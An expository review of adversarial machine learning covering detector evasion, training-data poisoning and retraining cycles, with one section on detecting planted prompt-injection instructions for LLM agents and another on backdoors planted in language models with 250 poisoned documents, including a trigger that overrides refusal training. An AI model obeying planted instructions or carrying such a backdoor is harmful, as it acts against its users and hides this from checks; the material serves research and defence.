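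Early disguises requested too many permissions, so the researchers limited each piece to one new permission and excluded permissions that Android classes as dangerous. Every malicious app then got past DREBIN, not counting those on which the software failed with an error. Most alterations took less than 100 seconds. The researchers checked the altered apps by starting them on a simulated phone, which doesn't test everything an app can do.

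The attack was equally successful against a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its points over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attacker did have to change more features, but the altered apps were similar in size and other overall statistics to those made to pass the ordinary version. One piece of code can change many features at once, so the number of features changed had overstated the protection. The conditions on real objects can therefore prevent a thief from making even a small change in the numbers, while a programmer can easily make a large one.

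Other automated methods are less reliable. *Phantomware* (2026) used 11 published techniques for disguising malware to produce extra training data. Most of them failed to disguise a large share of the original programs, and all 11 together produced an average of about 1.4 disguised versions per program.

### Distance and meaning in text

A spammer who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" changes two yes/no features, because one word disappears and another appears. Deleting "cheap" changes only one feature, so it is the smaller change when measured by distance, but it may lose the point of the advertisement, which the replacement keeps. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, therefore proposed a cost function that accounts for which features can replace one another.

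Newer detectors turn a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Distances between embeddings track meaning better than counts of changed words do, but an adversary who optimises only the numbers can still produce meaningless text. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simple filter is fitted to tell a fake security warning from a legitimate email. The paper compares a sensible rewording of the warning with a string of random letters.

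| | Similarity to the original (1 = same direction) | Adversary's loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible rewording | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| Random letters | 0.735 | 0.443 |

The filter classifies both the rewording and the letters as legitimate, but an adversary free to write anything would choose the letters, which no recipient would act on. Preparing the filter for this adversary would therefore protect it against the wrong messages. Benfield and colleagues avoid this by requiring a minimum similarity, such as 0.9. The example uses only two emails, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Similarity is also only a rough measure of meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse what a message says but may barely change its embedding.

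*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) measures how much this matters for software agents built on language models. These agents read web pages and emails and carry out tasks for their users. Anyone who controls one of those pages can plant an instruction in it, such as an instruction to send them money. Liu and colleagues built a detector that examines each sentence and removes suspicious ones before the agent reads the text. The detector uses the embedding of the sentence alone and the change the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the full text.

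One objection to the usual methods for making detectors robust is that they assume attackers change features directly, features can take any value, and every change stays within a fixed distance. Text meets none of these assumptions. Words are discrete, most points in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence, and two sentences that give the same command can have embeddings far apart.

The tests used one fixed attack and one adaptive attack that kept rewriting the planted text in response to how the defended agent behaved. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. DataFilter, PIGuard and PromptLocate are earlier defences that also look for planted instructions.

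| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 60.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but missed more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. However, rewritten attacks did worse than fixed ones against both PromptLocate and an undefended agent. Rewriting helped most where a defence had learned to recognise the fixed text.

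Liu and colleagues then tried two ways of training their detector to handle rewording. In the first, they shifted the embeddings of malicious sentences in the direction that most confused the detector, changing each number by no more than a set limit. They then trained the detector on the shifted embeddings, which might not correspond to any possible sentence. In the second, a language model with no information about the detector paraphrased the malicious sentences, and they trained the detector on the embeddings of the paraphrases.

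The two methods gave nearly the same trade-off between attacks stopped and tasks completed, although the researchers' own objection suggests that the first should do much worse. Paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more tasks. On AgentDojo, training could reduce successful adaptive attacks to zero with a modest loss of completed tasks. Results varied by type of work, and on tasks involving the software site GitHub, the agent completed many fewer tasks and gained little protection.

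So training a detector on impossible changes can still teach it something useful about possible ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical guarantees developed for continuous changes might also apply to planted instructions, but they didn't test this. Such a guarantee would mean that no shift below a certain size changes the verdict. It wouldn't cover a paraphrase whose embedding lies further away, and attackers can choose their paraphrases freely.

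### Hiding among normal records

An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of past fraud. It flags records that differ from most others, on the assumption that common records are normal, so an adversary's records have to look ordinary. Skillicorn warns that these detectors often fail because adversaries deliberately place their records close to normal ones. The detectors also tend to miss what he calls inliers, records that lie within the overall range of normal ones.

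In a simple case, half of a customer's payments are around £20, for groceries, and half around £800, for rent. The average is £410. A detector that measures distance from the average would rate a theft of £410 as the most normal payment possible, though the customer has never made one like it. A detector that counts similar past payments would find none near £410. But when records have dozens of features, nearly every genuine record is also some way from its neighbours, so having no close neighbours is weak evidence of fraud.

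A disguised record that closely resembles normal ones is even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of a bank's million payments are school fees sent abroad, and thieves make 100 payments that look just like them. If the bank flagged the whole group, it would catch the 100 frauds but also stop 10,000 honest payments. To do better, it needs a feature that the thieves haven't copied perfectly.

Skillicorn thinks adversaries who work together are easier for the bank to catch, because planning and cooperation make their records resemble one another. These records form loose clusters, though usually near the normal records. A lone adversary leaves no cluster, and the bank is unlikely to find one by looking for the oddest record. Adversaries try to look normal because they are pursuing a purpose, so the oddest record more probably belongs to a harmless eccentric, who has no reason to look normal.

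Trying to look normal can itself leave traces. An imitator who doesn't know what is normal may show the expected signs more strongly than ordinary people do. The opposite mistake is to be too bland, like a social media account that posts only harmless remarks. Skillicorn also describes "purpose tremor", the loss of fluency when people do deliberately what they normally do without thinking. Most people slide a key into a lock easily until they concentrate on it. In the same way, ordinary people never ask how many friends a normal person has online, or of what kind. They add friends one at a time for local reasons, and the resulting pattern is hard to construct on purpose.

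He adds that adversaries may react to a reminder that somebody is collecting data, while other people ignore it. Pickpockets used the same principle when they shouted a warning about pickpockets and watched where people put their hands.

Skillicorn bases these observations on his professional experience and gives no measurements for them. Two studies on other subjects offer partial checks. The surplus permissions in Pierazzi and colleagues' first disguised apps were a form of overshooting. Once the researchers limited permissions, the great majority of the disguised apps fell within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps on each statistic they compared, though apps altered to pass the hardened detector tended towards the high end. The copied answers that Camacho and Conover found in Colombia were a large-scale example of blandness.

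The difference probably comes from how well the imitators could measure what was normal and how much trouble they took. The researchers had more than 150,000 harmless apps to compare with, while the Colombian officials only needed answers that qualified. Neither case tests purpose tremor, which concerns people's spontaneous behaviour.

### What real attackers do

Most attacks that researchers publish rely on calculation, often using gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals seldom bother, because simple tactics work. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deployed detector had been uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers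 examined a small number of the others and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

This sample could easily have missed the best disguises. The company supplied only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently, but an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible, like the one Biggio and colleagues describe, produces pages that the detector misclassifies with high confidence. An altered page also doesn't reveal how its maker chose the alterations. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim.

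Their argument from cost is stronger. In a 2021 contest, teams competed to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with the fewest queries. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. For a criminal, the quicker method may well be better, but research papers rarely count working time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none included the cost of people's work.

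Working systems also have defences besides the model. Facebook's spam defences have several layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the first layers block mass activity such as repeated queries. An attacker doesn't learn the verdict immediately and may never find out which layer stopped a message. Calculating the perfect disguise for one model is therefore of limited use against such a system.

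Later reviews mostly agree. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks and found that researchers without malicious aims had carried out some of them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as impractical against network intrusion detectors, whose features depend heavily on one another. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that no intruder is known to have used gradients, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

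*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better field evidence. The team collected 451,000 real phishing pages and inspected 6,000 that research detectors had missed. For the four detectors that compare logos, 35% to 76% of the misses involved visible changes, such as a missing logo, different colours or added text. Some of these changes may not have been attempts at evasion. Outdated logos accounted for up to 19% of one detector's misses, and a phisher may have copied an old page.

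The other missed pages had logos very similar to the genuine ones, and many scored a little below the detector's threshold for recognising the brand. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be tuning their logos to stay just below it. These near misses are weak evidence of deliberate tuning, because any missed page scores below the threshold, a good copy will naturally score close to it, and the phishers had little reason to target research models.

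An attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that one could try random changes, keep the best and repeat. It has been harder to make disguised records that still work and don't all look alike. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the optimisation takes far fewer resources than building a tool to produce varied attacks without obvious marks.

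Language models now do much of the work of disguising text. They can reword a message many times while preserving its meaning and keeping it natural, which meets two of the conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set. The adaptive attack that broke through PIGuard and the one that Canale ran against security alerts both worked by automated rewriting, without access to the target's gradients. Researchers ran both in simulated workplaces, so the results show that such attacks are possible, but not how many criminals use them.

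## How adversaries shape the data used for training

Unlike evasion, which leaves the detector unchanged, poisoning makes the next detector worse. Kloft and Laskov (2010) write in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that the adversary only needs permission to add to the training data, not to overwrite it. Anyone who can send an email or a payment can add to that data without breaking into anything.

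### Ways into the training data

Many detectors collect their own training records. An intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like from the network it monitors, so an intruder can influence what it learns by sending traffic. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack on Polygraph, a tool that examined the traffic of computer worms and wrote signatures for recognising them. The attackers added noise to the worms' traffic, and Polygraph built its signatures from the noise instead of from the parts the worms needed. In an attack on a similar tool, Autograph, the attacking computer first behaved suspiciously so that Autograph would analyse its traffic, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate traffic. As a result, Autograph learned to block legitimate traffic.

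Adversaries can also corrupt the labels in training data. Email services learn from users who report messages as spam or as legitimate, and a spammer with many accounts can report their own spam as legitimate. Wrong labels do little damage if they are random. In one experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, an attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a detector. When the attacker instead flipped the labels of the records that the detector classified most confidently, 30% was enough.

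Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Developers also pay contractors to write examples for later stages of training, and an attacker could get hired as one.

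Selecting odd records for training, a habit Skillicorn warned about, gives an adversary more influence over the data. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, and its analysts investigate and label only the 1,000 oddest. A fraudster who makes 100 payments odd enough to be selected supplies 0.01% of all payments but 10% of the labelled data.

### Spoiling a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried poisoning SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They first targeted legitimate mail in general, then individual messages. They simulated an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack email as spam.

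The correct label is what makes the attack work. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail:

score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

The spam filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most telling words into a score for the message. If a spammer sends emails containing a whole dictionary and the organisation labels them as spam, the filter learns to treat every word in the dictionary as a sign of spam.

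Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score, before any adjustment, is 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary emails to the spam puts the word in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and raises its score to 0.68. The score of a common word hardly changes. If "meeting" appeared in 1,000 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate ones, its score would rise only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of rarer words, for which the filter has little other evidence.

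In the experiment, 101 attack emails among 10,000 ordinary ones caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Attack emails built from an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues expected users to abandon a filter this inaccurate, which would let the spammer's advertisements through.

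The attacker sent only 1% of the messages, but they were very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An organisation could weaken the attack by limiting how many words its filter learns from any one message, though the filter would then learn less from long legitimate emails.

The second attack blocks a specific email. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate target emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Other mail was largely unaffected, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

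Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that checks how each new message affects the filter before adding it to the training data. The defence trains a filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and counts the errors each version makes on 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if it does too much harm. Every dictionary email made the filter lose at least 6.8 legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message made it lose more than 4.4. The check caught all the dictionary emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

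The check failed completely against the attack on a single email. That attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, so its effect doesn't show up on the 50 test messages. The check is also slow, since it has to fit several small filters for every incoming message.

Another defence moved the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. A dictionary email raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With this defence, the filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker sent only 1% of the messages, it put almost all spam in its "unsure" category, so users would have had to sort most of the spam themselves.

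### A limit on every learning method

How much poisoned data could the best possible method withstand? Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who replaces a share β of the training examples with anything it likes. The adversary knows the true rule and the learning method, and has unlimited computing power. To guarantee an error rate below ε, for every possible rule and mix of records, a method needs

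β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the malicious share must be below 9.1%. For 1%, it must be below 0.99%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose payments start arriving through two new apps, P and Q. One app carries only honest payments and the other only frauds, but the bank doesn't know which is which. The honest app accounts for 10% of all honest payments, and the fraudulent app for 10% of all frauds. The bank has 1,100 payments labelled honest, 100 of which the adversary planted.

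| Payments labelled honest | Other payments | App P | App Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P is the honest app | 900 genuine | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
| If Q is the honest app | 900 genuine | 100 planted | 100 genuine |

The bank sees 900, 100 and 100 in both cases. The adversary does the same to the payments labelled as frauds, so those don't help the bank tell the cases apart either. The bank has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it will stop 10% of honest payments and pass 10% of frauds. Collecting more data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. In general, the two cases look alike when the planted records match the genuine ones, which means β = (1 − β)ε, so the limit is β = ε/(1 + ε).

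If the adversary plants fewer records, the honest app appears more often than the other among the payments labelled honest, and the bank can eventually tell them apart. But it may need a great deal of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where Δ is the distance between the malicious share and the limit, and d is the VC dimension of the family of rules. With ε at 10%, an increase in the malicious share from 8% to 9% makes Δ twelve times smaller, and the first term 144 times larger.

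Random labeling errors are much easier to tolerate than errors chosen by an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient learning methods can be adapted to cope when any share of the labels below one half is flipped at random. Random flips affect all kinds of record equally, so most labels for each kind remain correct. An adversary can instead concentrate the wrong labels on the records where they change the prediction.

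Ordinary fitting can still limit errors against such an adversary. Kearns and Li showed that a rule that makes close to the fewest possible errors on a large enough poisoned sample will have a true error rate below ε, provided β is below ε/4. With 1% of the data poisoned, fitting could therefore keep errors to about 4%, whereas SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The comparison is rough, because the theory assumes that a perfect rule exists, and finding the best-fitting rule can take an impractical amount of computing. Still, much of the damage probably came from SpamBayes scoring words separately, and a different method might have avoided it.

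The limit on malicious training data is far stricter for methods that learn from only one kind of record, as anomaly detectors often do. Suppose a payment counts as honest if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from n yes/no features. To reach a target error rate of ε, a method that sees only supposedly honest examples needs a malicious share below ε/(n − 1). With 30 features and a target of 10%, that is 0.34%.

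### One record that moves the boundary

With some methods, a single record can do serious damage. A support vector machine separates two groups of records with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides. Suppose a bank scores payments on one measure of risk, with past honest payments between 0 and 4 and past frauds between 8 and 12. The boundary is at 6, halfway between the riskiest honest payment and the least risky fraud.

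A thief now makes a harmless payment with a risk of 7, and the bank later labels it honest. The boundary moves to 7.5, so a theft with a risk of 7 will be accepted. The boundary would have moved just as far if the bank had a million other payments, because only the most extreme records of each group, the support vectors, determine its position. Skillicorn says the movement is also predictable, so adversaries can choose a record that moves the boundary to where they want it.

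Practical versions reduce this problem by letting some records fall on the wrong side of the boundary, at a price C for each unit by which they do so. The detector's weights are then

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

where xᵢ is a record and yᵢ its label, +1 or −1. One record can contribute at most C times its own length, so a planted record with ordinary values has limited influence. A record with extreme values can still have a lot. The bank can prevent this by capping every feature, but if it caps amounts at £5,000 it can no longer distinguish a £5,000 payment from a £50,000 one.

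An adversary can also use computation to search for the most damaging record to plant. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses the same kind of gradient search as evasion, but adjusts a planted record to increase the detector's errors. The method also works when the detector's boundary is curved. But Papernot and colleagues note that such searches take a lot of computing, because the effect of a training record on later errors is complicated and poorly understood.

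### Moving the average a little at a time

Kloft and Laskov studied a simple anomaly detector that calculates the mean of past records and accepts any new record within a fixed distance of it. Network security tools often used this method because it is fast. Suppose the fixed distance is 1 and the mean is calculated from 1,000 records. If an attacker wants to send a record at a distance of 3 from the mean, the mean must first move 2 toward it.

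The detector learns only from records it accepts, so the attacker can't plant records at the target. The attacker's best choice is a record exactly 1 unit from the current mean, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it and recalculates the mean, which moves very slightly. The region of accepted records moves with it, so the attacker can place the next record a little further out.

If the detector keeps all its data, the first planted record moves the mean by 1/1,001, the second by 1/1,002, and so on. After i planted records, the total movement is at most

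ln(1 + i/1,000)

Moving the mean by 2 therefore takes about 6,390 records. But if each new record replaces an average one, so that the mean is always computed from 1,000 records, each planted record moves it by 1/1,000 and 2,000 are enough. The difference between the two counts grows quickly with the distance the mean has to move.

| Movement needed | Planted records if the detector keeps everything | Planted records if each displaces an average one |
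|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping every record looks much safer, but the detector then adapts very slowly when honest customers change their habits. If it has 100,000 records and those habits shift by 1 unit, the next 1,000 payments will move the mean by only about 0.01, so the bank would keep stopping honest customers long after their habits had changed. Other ways of discarding old data don't stop the attacker. Discarding a random record gives the attacker the same progress on average. Discarding the record most similar to the new one still lets the mean move steadily, and faster when records have more features.

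Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the records and honest people supply the rest. Each planted record still moves the mean forward by 1/1,000. Each honest record pulls it back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. Once the two balance, the mean has moved by

ν / (1 − ν)

and further planting achieves nothing. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only 0.053, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 2 would take two-thirds of the traffic.

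A bank can try to keep ν low by limiting how many training records it accepts from any one customer or computer. This limit helps only if the adversary can't easily open more accounts, and the bank learns less from honest customers who make many payments.

The calculation also assumes that the detector continues to learn from every honest record. In practice, as the mean moves, the detector begins to flag honest records, which then no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring false positives. If these exceed a set rate, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and suspends learning. With a limit of 1%, the attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.063. The operator needs a version known to be safe and a way to recognise false positives. A sudden change in honest traffic could also trigger the reset, which would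 stop the detector from adapting to that change.

In a shorter paper on the same detector, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov tested these results on requests to a real web server. Real attacks needed movements much smaller than 2 radii, because the typical request in each of 20 types of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge of the accepted region. The predicted share of traffic an attacker needed to control to hide one type ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the hardest type to hide, an attacker with 14% of the traffic failed and one with 16% succeeded, close to the predicted 15.2%. Reaching that share might take many requests on a popular site but very few on a quiet one.

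An attacker who controlled all the incoming traffic made only about half the progress that was theoretically possible, because the planted records had to be real requests and could only approximate the ideal ones. Even so, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the detector's 250 training records (fewer than 90).

A year earlier, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning and a defence against it in *Antidote*. The detector they targeted used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and flagged traffic that departed from them. An attacker who adds bursts of traffic on one route can make variation along that route look normal. Variation is usually measured by squaring deviations from the mean, so large bursts count heavily. If traffic on a route normally has a standard deviation of 10 units, adding 100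 units one-twentieth of the time raises it to about 24.

Robust statistics limit the effect of extreme values. Adding one payment of £1 million to a set of payments hardly changes the median, but may change the mean a lot. Robust statistics offer less protection against records planted within the accepted range. Suppose honest records are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and an attacker supplies 20% of the data. Gradual poisoning would move the mean by 0.25, and the median by the same amount because the planted records all lie on one side. If honest records instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one-third, the median would move by only 0.11. A median can therefore help when most honest records are close to typical, but it gives little weight to honest people whose habits are unusual.

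Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and concluded that these were harder to poison than detectors in fields such as malware. Sensor readings have to obey the physics of the equipment, which probably leaves an attacker fewer plausible records to insert.

### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

An attacker's influence on the detector that uses a mean depends on their share of the data, because honest records counteract the attacker's records. Souly and colleagues found that this share hardly matters for some attacks on language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents that each contained a short passage of ordinary writing, then a chosen phrase, then gibberish.

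The attack was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. The model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces nonsense. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

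Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

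A likely explanation is that clean text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Such a small share of poisoned documents can succeed without violating Kearns and Li's result because that result concerns average error, which a backdoor barely affects since ordinary users never type the trigger. A model can therefore pass every normal test and still contain the backdoor. The attack on a single email worked similarly, by changing words that mattered to one message and few others.

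If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as models grow, larger models become easier targets, because their larger training sets give an attacker more places to put those documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. An attacker could alter an estimated 0.27% of Dolma, and the same share of the largest training set in the experiment would be about 700 million tokens.

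The experiments don't show a complete attack on a working system. The backdoors were simple, and more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned examples. The largest model was small compared with today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

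Defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. Filtering out documents full of gibberish should be fairly easy. But an attacker can choose a less obvious behaviour, and Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt without including that prompt in the training text. Stricter filters also discard more of the useful documents. Even a filter that caught 99% of poisoned documents would miss 250 out of 25,000.

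### Tracing records and voting

If a defender records where each training example came from, finding one planted record can lead to others from the same source. The defender can then remove them all and refit the model. This requires storing information about who sent what, which may be sensitive. An adversary can weaken the defense by using many sources. The defense also depends on somebody noticing the attack, and the owner of a model with a backdoor may have no reason to look for one.

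Voting among several predictors can protect against tampered training data even if nobody notices the tampering. Skillicorn recommends these ensembles because they are harder to manipulate than a single predictor. If each predictor learns from a separate part of the data, the ensemble can also guarantee some protection. Suppose a bank divides its past payments into 101 parts, assigning each payment by a fixed rule that depends only on that payment, and fits a detector to each part. A new payment goes through if most of the detectors pass it.

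Each planted payment can affect only one part, and so at most one vote. If 80 detectors flag a payment and 21 pass it, an adversary has to change 30 votes to get the payment approved. The bank can therefore be certain that 29 or fewer planted payments did not change the verdict, whatever they contained. The guarantee holds even for support vector machines, since it doesn't matter how far a planted payment moves one detector's boundary.

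Splitting the training data among 101 detectors reduces accuracy. With a million past payments, each detector learns from fewer than 10,000 and may see too few examples of a rare fraud to recognise it. Close votes also offer little protection. If 51 detectors flag a payment and 50 pass it, a single planted record could have decided the outcome.

Guaranteeing that 250 planted documents could not change a large language model's answer would be impractical. A developer would need to train at least 501 separate models, each on about 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to give the same answer.

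## What happens when the detector is retrained after every round

Poisoning is possible because banks and email services keep refitting their detectors, largely to deal with evasion. They put a detector into use, wait until unwanted records start getting through, label the new records and fit again. Björkegren and colleagues call this the industry approach, and note that it is usually combined with keeping the rule secret. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described repeated rebuilding, mostly by hand, as the only remedy available.

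### One round behind

The two-feature bank shows how retraining can go wrong. It can flag payments with an empty reference field (rule A), which fraudsters can easily fill in, or payments to a new receiving account (rule B), which they can't afford to disguise. Suppose that after each round the bank picks whichever rule makes fewer errors on the latest 1,000 records.

| Round | Rule in use | Errors of A on this round's records | Errors of B on this round's records | Rule chosen next |
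|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 525 | 200 | B |
| 2 | B | 50 | 200 | A |
| 3 | A | 525 | 200 | B |
| 4 | B | 50 | 200 | A |

While the bank uses A, fraudsters fill in the reference field and A fails. Once the bank switches to B, they stop filling it in, so an empty field becomes an excellent sign of fraud again and the bank switches back to A. The bank averages about 362 errors a round, compared with 200 if it had kept B. Each rule is the best one for the records it was fitted to, but the fraudsters change their behavior after the bank chooses it.

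The table also assumes that the bank learns the truth about every payment. In practice it investigates the payments it stops, but doesn't find out about a fraud it passed until somebody complains. In round 1 all 500 frauds pass. Suppose customers have reported a share q of them by the time the bank refits, and the bank treats the rest as honest. Rule A then appears to make 25 + 500q errors and rule B 500 − 300q, so B looks better only if q is above about 59%. If customers have reported half the frauds, A appears to make 275 errors and B 350, so the bank keeps A even though it lets every fraud through.

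Waiting for more complaints would correct the labels but leave A in use for longer. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a social media platform, for example, might take years to learn that foreign actors had gamed its ranking of posts.

### Camouflage words that regain their value

Dalvi and colleagues found the same kind of cycle when they let their spammer and filter play repeatedly on the Ling-Spam messages. The spammer could only add words. In each round, it fitted a naive Bayes copy to the current filter's verdicts and added the words that the copy treated as the best evidence of good mail. The filter then adapted. The two sides never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values.

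The word "syntax" from the earlier example appears in 1% of spam and 40% of good mail, so it lowers a message's spam score by 3.7, and adding it helps spam get past the filter. Suppose spammers add it to 95% of their messages. A model retrained on those messages gives the word a weight of log(0.95/0.40) = +0.9, so it now slightly raises the score. The spammers drop it and add other words instead. In the next round, "syntax" is back to 1% of spam, so the retrained model gives it a weight of −3.7 again, and spammers benefit from adding it once more.

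Unlike an ordinary refitted filter, this one accounted for the spammer's disguise when it classified each message. It beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but it still alternated. Every round started from the same original messages, so nothing in the new training data showed that spammers had used "syntax" two rounds earlier. The new models were also trained on the filter's classifications instead of true labels.

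### A thousand rounds in simulation

An obvious remedy is to keep the old records. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining on all the rounds so far and, separately, on the latest round only. In the simulation, a programme pays each person an amount that it predicts from three behaviours. The right amount depends almost entirely on the first behaviour, which is also the easiest to change. Some people can change their behaviour ten times as easily as others. Everybody knows the rule and responds in their own best interest. The loss is the average squared difference between what a person gets and what they should get.

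Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, has a loss of 0.27 if nobody responds to the rule. It gives the first behaviour a weight of 3.04, close to the true value of 3. Once people respond, the loss is 3,961. The costs in the simulation imply that most people add about 9 points to their payment by gaming the rule, while those who game easily add about 93. The loss is large because the two groups gain different amounts. If everyone gamed equally well, the programme could subtract the same amount from every payment.

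| Rule | Loss when refitted on all rounds so far | Loss when refitted on the latest round only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,961 | 3,961 |
| After 1 refit | 626 | 626 |
| After 2 refits | 8.4 | 4,332 |
| After 3 refits | 4.4 | 619 |
| After 100 refits | 2.1 | – |
| After 1,000 refits | 1.96 | 11,612 |
| After 1,001 refits | – | 565 |

A rule that Björkegren and colleagues fitted to the expected response from the start had a loss of 1.94.

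The first refit cut the weight on the first behaviour to 0.06 because people had inflated that behaviour. But it repeated the original mistake by putting weights of 2.09 on the second behaviour and −1.67 on the third, which hardly anyone had yet had a reason to change. People then changed those, and the easy gamers gained about 39 points. By the second refit, the pooled data included gaming of all three behaviours, and the loss fell to 8.4. When the programme used only the latest round, the first behaviour looked reliable again, so its weight rose to 3.11. The programme kept alternating between two rules, and the worse of them became even worse.

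Even with all the data, progress became slow. After three refits, the loss was still more than twice that of the rule fitted to the response. After a hundred, it was within 9%, and it took a thousand refits to close nearly all of the remaining gap. A programme that announced a new rule every week would need 19 years to do that many.

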